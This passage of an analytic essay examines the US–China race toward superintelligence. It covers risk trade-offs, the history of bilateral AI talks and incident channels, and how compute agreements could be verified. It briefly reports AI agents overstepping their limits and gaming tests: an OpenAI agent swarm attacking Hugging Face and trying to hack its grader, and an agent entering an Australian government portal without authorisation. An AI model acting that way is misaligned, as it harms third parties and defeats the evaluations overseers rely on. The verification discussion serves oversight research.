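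Supporters of a race usually think that careful developers can keep the danger small. Amodei says the risk depends on how people build AI and so isn't a fixed probability. Others think the risk is higher. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton estimates a 10 to 20% chance that AI will end humanity within thirty years, according to the Korea Times. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These figures are opinions, and power-seeking AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe.

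The best recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that did not call for it. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thinks a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months of his September essay. The incident shows that a leading American company failed to control a system weaker than superintelligence, which makes it harder to assume that an American victory would be a careful one. It doesn't show that superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

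How much risk is worth taking depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose that racing harder raises the chance of a democratic victory from 60% to 80%, but also raises the chance of catastrophe, whichever side wins, from 10% to 15%. If a safe democratic victory has a value of 100 for humanity and a catastrophe has a value of 0, racing harder is better only if a safe Chinese victory has a value below about 74. If racing harder instead raises the chance of catastrophe to 30%, that threshold falls to about 9, so a Chinese victory would have to be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the possibility of an agreement between the two sides, but it shows why people who both prefer a democratic victory can disagree about racing.

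### Can a lead be kept and spent on safety?

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and argues that the safety rules under discussion would reduce American progress by only 1 or 2%. On that estimate, the United States could adopt the rules and easily stay ahead. The same would be true if the lead were five to one, as the Korea Times' figures imply.

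Slowing down by a year or two, as Amodei wants, could use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. If computing power grows fourfold a year in both countries, a tenfold advantage amounts to about 20 months and a fivefold one to about 14. The gap in model performance is narrower than the gap in computing power. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that DeepSeek had joined the three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier. Chhabra's "several years" also depends on how soon China can make its own advanced chips.

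History gives little reason to expect a leader to use its advantage to be more cautious. When American officials expected a long nuclear monopoly, they saw less need to make concessions. The United States also kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was well ahead. In September 2026 Trump insisted that the United States was leading China, as Rendall and colleagues note, but according to KPBS he called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy". Amodei has at least proposed how to use a lead, and Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, but no company can slow the others down by itself.

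### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The Chinese government's public plans mostly concern spreading AI through the economy, but some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called superintelligence the ultimate goal, and DeepSeek has long said it wants to build AGI. Such ambitions are weak evidence of a state programme, because American companies announced the same aims before their government took much interest.

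China's smaller share of computing power makes a secret crash programme harder but not impossible. Evidence of one might include a large project under military control, a sudden end to published research, or a growing number of chips whose use nobody could explain. Rendall and colleagues see no sign of nuclear-style secrecy, which is a good reason not to assume China is already racing. But supporters of a lead also want protection in case it starts.

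### How bad would a rival's victory be?

Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia. The Chinese government's record supports them. In Xinjiang it has used cameras, phone data and police software to choose people for detention. But a government that represses its own people will not necessarily try to rule the rest of the world. Amodei acknowledges that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's use of AI.

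The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not use it to conquer the world, though some Americans called for a preventive war. This is probably the best historical evidence that a democracy can be trusted with a great advantage. But the bomb did not give the people who controlled it power over other Americans, whereas superintelligence might. The monopoly also fell far short of complete dominance, since it did not stop Stalin from taking control of Eastern Europe.

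It is also unclear how large a Chinese lead would have to be to threaten other countries. Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination. Military power also depends on factories, energy and allies. With a six-month lead, China might sell better software and have better drones but still be unable to impose its will on anyone.

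Most people live in neither the United States nor China and would depend on the winner's goodwill. During the pandemic, both governments put their own people first, and the vaccines they shared were mostly ones they could spare. A country that owned the only superintelligence would have much stronger reasons to keep it to itself.

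## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have agreed about particular dangers of AI while competing over advanced chips. Since 2024 they have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. American officials say the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 to keep people involved in military decisions, but China has not confirmed this. None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

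### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans called the meeting "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no rules or projects, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

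Geopolitechs concludes that China treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations, much as it had treated climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. White House and State Department specialists in technology and security led the American delegation, among them Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, and the agencies that usually handle technical questions about AI played only a supporting role. The Americans complained that China misused AI, the Chinese complained about American limits on chip sales, and neither side had much to offer on the other's complaint.

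The United States and China held no second round of AI talks under Biden, and the Trump administration at first showed more interest in chips than in safety talks. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls the result a two-year freeze.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the agreement the most significant advance in a process with otherwise modest results.

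The statement probably required neither country to give anything up. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in its nuclear decisions. China's leaders have always kept their nuclear weapons under tight central control and are unlikely to have wanted a machine to decide for them. The statement still allows both militaries to use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, so a false alarm could mislead the person who decides. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing quoted by AI Safety China, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would rather have the two countries agree on detailed red lines and then bring in Russia, Britain and France.

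A promise that is easy for a government to make can limit its choices later. If missiles become so fast that generals want automatic retaliation, their opponents could cite the Lima statement, which affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The American government issued no matching statement at the time, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready for talks.

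Trump sounded doubtful. He told Fox News that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", though he added that he wanted some. But his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would agree on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. He also said American models were improving very quickly, citing a sudden jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos. Researchers at a leading Chinese foreign policy institute had cited the same model that month as a sign of how fast the risks were growing.

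Keeping powerful models from terrorists is a common interest in the strict sense, because neither government gains if terrorists get them. But a serious protocol would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies rely more on open models to win users abroad. Neither government has announced that China offered to restrict open models, so it is hard to know whether the protocol was ever more than an idea.

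Chinese scholars suggested a wider agenda, although they don't speak for their government. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed narrow projects instead, such as exchanging methods for testing models and rehearsing AI emergencies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the exchanges to be reciprocal. She thought China would not accept "being folded passively" into review systems that the United States had designed alone. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, proposed that the two countries "check brakes before setting off".

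Bessent said talks might begin within four to eight weeks, but he did not put a specific proposal to Chinese officials for four months. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). The same month, People's Daily Online's *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing Chinese AI and putting up barriers to cooperation. In July, Reuters' sources expected the first AI talks of Trump's presidency in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

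### The September agreement

On 8 September, Bessent said that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). Twelve days later, he met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), the talks left out American controls on chip exports, which China most wanted to change.

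Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both lists, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
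| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| What the countries did | "Established" the dialogue | Agreed "on the establishment" of the dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | Agreed to set up a channel for SI incidents | Agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents |

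The two governments' lists of commitments are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry, in a separate statement, said only that it valued the American term. The difference is small, but it shows how the American government could describe a polite Chinese response as an agreement.

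Neither government explained what counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. On 3 October, a week after the announcement, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the notification system as something the United States was going to propose. The presidents seem to have agreed to have a channel and left their officials to work out what it was for.

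The purpose is sensible enough. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If it had entered a Chinese government system instead, officials in Beijing could reasonably have taken it for American spying and retaliated. An early warning from Washington might have prevented that. Xiao had warned in May that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

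Setting up the channel doesn't require either country to give up an advantage, but using it might. A government that reports an accident reveals that one of its companies has lost control of a system, and perhaps what the system can do. It also relies on the company to tell it about the accident in time. A government that receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it, since a spy agency could pass off a real attack as an accident. The other government may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a telephone link for such occasions.

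Xi gently criticised American policy during the visit. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that he told Trump the countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents would make good use of their AI talks and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)).

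### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports him saying that the relationship as a whole would depend on recognising "where common purpose must prevail over competing interests". Senior members of Trump's government rarely come so close to claiming that common interests can override rivalry. But he was talking about trade as much as AI, and he didn't name any interest that the United States would give up.

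The alert channel was still not working in mid-November, about seven weeks after the governments announced it. Officials had largely relied on contacting each other directly, according to Reuters sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

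China has neither confirmed nor denied Bessent's account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese Foreign Ministry used similar general language and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. It also did not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xi may well have said something that Bessent understood in this way. But the 2024 Lima statement, which both governments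 put in writing, is firmer evidence of agreement than Bessent's summary of a conversation.

Bessent also described two different rules. A human role in "any" military decision would cover every shot, while a ban on autonomy in "major" actions might only require a general to approve the start of an operation. The stricter rule would be very hard to keep. Since the 1980s, American warships have carried guns that can automatically fire at incoming missiles, because a sailor could not react in time. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

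A strict version of the rule would require both countries to give up something they want. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand its use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies. An army that waits for human approval loses some of that speed. A strict military rule would therefore be the best evidence of real restraint of anything the two governments have discussed, but there is also the least evidence that they have agreed to it. American law doesn't impose such a rule either, since Congress has not passed two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to protect human judgement in the use of military AI.

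Trump described the results more broadly than Bessent. He announced "joint guardrails" but has not said what they are. He also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". At the summit, he had promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI. These positions are compatible if he is willing to agree a few rules with Xi but not to accept rules made by an international body.

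The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Trump told Fox News about two weeks beforehand that Xi was coming, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade may take up most of their time. They are still negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their trade truce runs out on 10 January.

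### Chips and supply chains

While its diplomats discussed AI safety, the American government was trying to limit how much AI China could build. In October 2022 it began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Trump has loosened the limits at times, and in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell approved Chinese customers its H200, which is less powerful than its best chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies were ordering few because they were trying to develop their own.

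A Chinese company that could not import the best American chips under the controls could still rent time on them in another country's data centre. Three or four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies, and those of certain other countries, from doing this. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration doesn't mention China, but its signatories promise to keep sensitive technologies from "hostile actors" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). A Chinese spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI was "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form exclusive groups.

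Bessent insists that the military agreement has "nothing to do with competition". Keeping the subjects apart can help, because a dispute over chips then need not end the talks on accidents, but it also limits what the talks can achieve. Before the September summit, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia, quoted in Asia Times, predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no concessions on the matters China cared about, such as access to technology. The September agreement was close to that forecast. Easing chip controls is the largest concession the United States could make, and China has no obvious reason to make a large concession of its own while those controls are excluded from the talks.

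Bessent also said in his CNBC interview that Chinese models were "dangerous", blamed them for AI-based attacks and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This is a simple case of the security dilemma, because Chinese leaders see the measures that preserve the American lead as an attempt to hold their country back.

### China's bid to lead global rules

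China presents itself as the country that wants common rules. In 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which gives the United Nations the central role, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026 Xi again called for shared rules and technical standards. China has given up little by taking this position so far. UN bodies have no power to limit Chinese AI, many of the UN's developing countries are friendly to China, and common standards could make it easier for Chinese companies to sell abroad. China has also rejected proposals to slow AI development, so its support for global governance does not show that it is willing to restrain its own.

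The UN created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others compare their policies. Neither body can make binding rules, and both deal only with non-military uses. Even so, the United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's members in the General Assembly in February 2026, while China voted in favour.

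The two countries were more accommodating in 2024, when each co-sponsored the other's non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on AI. Since then the American government has become less willing to endorse international work on AI, even work that would not restrict it.

### Appeals to slow down

In September 2026, people inside the AI companies asked for much more than the governments were discussing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and its competitors of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A few days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman and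 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, supported Amodei's appeal.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* describes how Trump portrayed the calls for restraint as a plot to help China, while Chinese officials portrayed them as a plot to help the United States. They could not both be right about whom restraint would favour. If a government assumes that any plan to slow down is a rival's scheme, a plan that looks fair to both sides will be hard to find.

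Both governments softened their language within about two weeks, in time for Xi's visit. But the agreement they reached in response to the appeals covered misuse and accidents, on which they already agreed, and neither published list mentions the pace of development.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. In 2025 he had called on Trump to win "the AI War". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither the United States nor China has changed its policy in response.

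### A first step, or talk that costs nothing?

People who see the agreements as a first step can point out that arms control also began modestly. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, which didn't require either to give up any weapons. They agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles nine years later. Their scientists had also discussed how to detect nuclear tests for years before the test ban. If American and Chinese experts learn to test AI models using the same methods, their governments will have a common measure to use if they ever want to set a limit.

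Analysts quoted by CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no breakthrough in September but thought working groups could keep disputes from getting worse. Others, in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026), thought the new channel might matter more than the extended trade truce. In September, before the summit, Xiao argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. On this view, it is unreasonable to demand sacrifices from two governments that have barely begun to talk.

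Sceptics can answer that the United States and China have already agreed to hold talks on AI three times, in November 2023, May 2026 and September 2026. Agreeing was easy each time because talks commit neither country to anything, and the talks that followed the first agreement stopped after one meeting. The AI channel also compares poorly with the American-Soviet hotline. Officials signed a detailed agreement on the hotline in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August. The AI channel had no public definition of an incident when the presidents announced it, and it was not operating when they next met.

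The sceptics have the stronger case on the second test, because neither country has clearly given up anything it wanted to keep. The agreements can still be useful, since a warning channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings and could prevent a war without restricting anyone's AI. Such a channel would support a weak form of the limitation version of the claim, in which rivals keep competing but try to avoid an accidental war.

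It would be fairly easy to tell if the agreements were becoming more serious. For example, the governments could publish a definition of an incident, or China could put the military understanding in writing. It would be even better evidence if one government called the other to report an embarrassing accident that it could have kept secret.

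## What would a common goal need in order to hold, and does AI supply it?

The AI agreements that the United States and China have made so far required them to give up far less than a promise not to build superintelligence would. Earlier agreements between rivals suggest six conditions under which such a promise might hold: a danger that both governments believe is real, a way to check for cheating, few actors or an input that governments can control, a fair share of the benefits, a penalty for cheating, and support at home. The Montreal Protocol met all six reasonably well.

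### How far the past can guide

The successes that advocates cite can't show which conditions matter, because failed agreements may have met the same ones. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security mostly did not. In the fields where treaties mostly failed, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Complaints procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

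Oversight may achieve little alone and still be necessary for enforcement, because inspectors can only report a violation and someone else has to act on the report. So the study's result on oversight doesn't necessarily count against AI inspectors. The study also leaves out treaties between two countries, such as SALT and the INF Treaty, which are closer to an American-Chinese deal than most of the treaties it includes. And some treaties may show no effect only because nobody has studied them well, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers.

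They add that treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to do better, which is mildly encouraging for a deal between two countries. But studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour. Repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit because they expect no punishment for breaking them. A government could sign an AI treaty for the same reason.

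Hatz argues that even if a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI, we can learn from finding out why. Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style regime could suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to build and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI became cheap to build, he thinks genetic engineering would be a better model. The right precedent therefore depends on how much computing power dangerous AI requires, which could change within a few years.

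### A danger both governments believe in

Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on a test ban after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both. Neither Trump nor Xi has had a comparable fright over AI.

Many researchers are more worried. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Of those surveyed, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In the earlier worked example, a 10% risk was enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But both governments would have to believe the risk was that high, and most of the surveyed researchers put it lower.

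Chinese institutions also worry about AI, though often about other problems. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, finds that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Over 60% of them concerned security and reliability, privacy and human rights, or transparency. A government can deal with many such problems at home, whatever its rival does.

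Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could change minds quickly. It might, but such a shock can also intensify rivalry, as the first Soviet bomb did when it quickly increased American support for building a hydrogen bomb. After the AI accidents of summer 2026, the two governments agreed on a warning channel but did not agree on any limits.

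### How soon must cheating come to light?

The 1963 test ban covered only tests that other countries could detect from outside. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it for years. The more a country can gain by cheating before anyone notices, the better verification has to be.

Suppose the two governments play the original prisoner's dilemma, without any risk of catastrophe, every month. Mutual restraint gives each of them 3 a month, and mutual racing gives each 1. A government that races in secret gets 4 a month until its rival finds out, after which both race permanently. Each month counts d times as much as the one before, because governments care less about the distant future and can't be sure the contest will last.

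Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. If cheating goes unseen for k months, it brings 4(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) during those months and d^k/(1 − d) from the racing afterwards. Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3d^k, which gives:

d^k ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

With d at 0.9, the agreement can hold with a delay of up to about 10 months. If secret racing yields 10 a month instead of 4, the right-hand side becomes (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or 7/9, and the maximum delay falls to about 2 months. The table shows how this maximum changes with the cheat's payoff and the governments' patience.

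| Monthly payoff from secret racing | Impatient (d = 0.8) | d = 0.9 | Patient (d = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | 10 months | 9 years |
| 10 | 1 month | 2 months | 2 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 6 days | 2 months |

A government with a d of 0.9 is already fairly impatient, since it values a gain a year away at only 28% of the same gain today. A government that expected the race to end soon might be even more impatient.

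Real inspectors can't promise to find a violation by a fixed date. Suppose instead that they have the same chance of finding it every month. With d at 0.9, restraint holds if that chance is at least 6% when secret racing yields 4, or 39% when it yields 10. Four independent methods that each had a 12% monthly chance would together have about a 40% chance, so several imperfect checks could be enough. The methods would have to be independent, though, and a well-hidden site might defeat all four.

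This reasoning fails if cheating brings a decisive advantage. The threat in the example is that the other government will start racing too and reduce the cheat's payoff to 1. A government that had already won could ignore that threat. If it kept receiving 4 every month for ever, cheating would beat restraint at any value of d.

Inspectors would then have to find the project before it succeeded. If a secret project took a year and inspectors had a 10% chance of finding it each month, it would have a 28% chance of finishing undetected. If their monthly chance were 25%, the project's chance would fall to about 3%. Fear of losing control might deter some governments from cheating, but one confident in its own engineers would still be tempted.

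### What could inspectors check?

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that a country has described its declared work accurately and that this work follows the rules. They also have to check that the country is doing no undeclared work, either in data centres they know about or in hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think six sources could eventually give meaningful evidence of compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Governments could use these soonest, but a small and loyal team might keep its secret. The other three are technical. Security features inside AI chips could log what the chips do, devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through, and sensors could measure the electricity the chips use. For now, Baker and colleagues expect that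 a determined state could get round the technical measures.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one way to check how a model was trained. The developer would save copies of the unfinished model at intervals during training and record which data it used. Inspectors would later repeat a few stretches of the training and check that they get the same results. They would also need to know how much computing the chips did in total, since a developer could otherwise declare one training run and hide another. Power sensors could supply that figure.

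Researchers are still developing the parts of a verification system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a group of chips in a way both sides could trust. The design is only a schematic, and it does not settle how to tell whether the recorded work was allowed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports measurements from a single Nvidia H200 chip. The related data include training hidden inside declared work for users, as a cheat might hide it. Nobody has built a prototype of the most ambitious system, in which several governments would each have to approve a training run before the chips would start. Its designers would have to decide, for instance, what should happen if one government did not answer.

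*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes the simpler method of pointing cameras at the chips to check that nobody removes, adds or alters them. Data centres already have security cameras, but foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own.

In 1946 Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would identify targets for bombing. AI companies and governments would fear that inspectors might steal a model or learn how to copy it. Baker and colleagues therefore want machines to analyse the evidence without revealing the secrets to anyone, but each side would have to trust the machines. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied having any, but China would be unlikely to rely on inspection machines that its rival had designed alone.

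Hidden chips may be the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and asked which parts would fail first as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips. They think inspectors could control the chips in known data centres fairly reliably, because they could cut the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips also looks feasible. Finding chips already hidden gets much harder as the sites get smaller.

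The research group Epoch AI has located data centres housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could certainly find more. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

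A ban on AI research would be harder to check than a ban on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that could recognise forbidden methods on monitored chips. The software would not detect research in a small secret data centre, but it could still prevent methods discovered in secret from being used on the largest computers.

### An input that someone can control

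A few factories made most of the world's CFCs, which helped governments phase them out. Advanced AI chips come from an even narrower supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield points out that each item on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies.

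AI meets this condition fairly well today, but that may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a system that took 10,000 chips to train would take 16 after about six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing power by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

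Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could keep lowering the legal limit as algorithms improved, based on tests of what newly trained models can do. That would keep the rule up to date, but a lower limit would also cover smaller data centres, which satellites may miss. And if China learns to make its own advanced chips, the United States and its allies will no longer control the supply.

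A trained model is also easy to copy. Controls on chips can make a dangerous system harder to build and run, but they can't undo the release of a model.

### A fair share of the benefits

China and India objected to the Montreal Protocol until rich countries offered to help pay for the change. With AI, governments could offer chips, cheap use of advanced models, money or a vote on the rules. Belfield would have an international AI agency both promote access to AI and check for misuse, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. Hatz describes a similar proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", in which countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and deny important inputs to countries that refused to join. Critics say such a club could widen the gap between countries with and without advanced AI.

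It is easier to promise to share benefits before anyone owns them. COVAX's richer members supported equal access to vaccines in 2020 and then kept most of the early doses. A country might trust chips it already has more than a promise of access to a future model. But it could also use those chips to break the agreement, as India used peaceful nuclear aid to build an explosive.

Money can't settle who leads. If the United States and China both stopped training larger models, the United States would keep its lead in computing power, and Chinese leaders might see the freeze as a way to keep them behind. American officials might complain that China had given up only a race it was losing. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty. The World Internet Conference report treats export controls as part of a "zero-sum" mindset that makes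 cooperation harder, so China would probably want the safety talks to cover export controls. So far, the talks have left them out.

### A penalty for cheating

Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with countries that didn't join. The United States and China could put similar pressure on most countries, which have no other source of advanced chips. They have less leverage over each other. Washington already refuses to sell China its best chips, so it can't threaten to stop. If it sold them under an agreement and could check how Chinese companies used them, China would risk losing access to them by cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how chips are used could replace some of the current blanket bans.

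China can retaliate too, for example by restricting exports of the rare earth metals that American manufacturers need. Either side could also threaten sabotage. In most cases, though, the main penalty would be that the race resumed, as in the worked example, and that would not deter a country that had already won.

### Support at home

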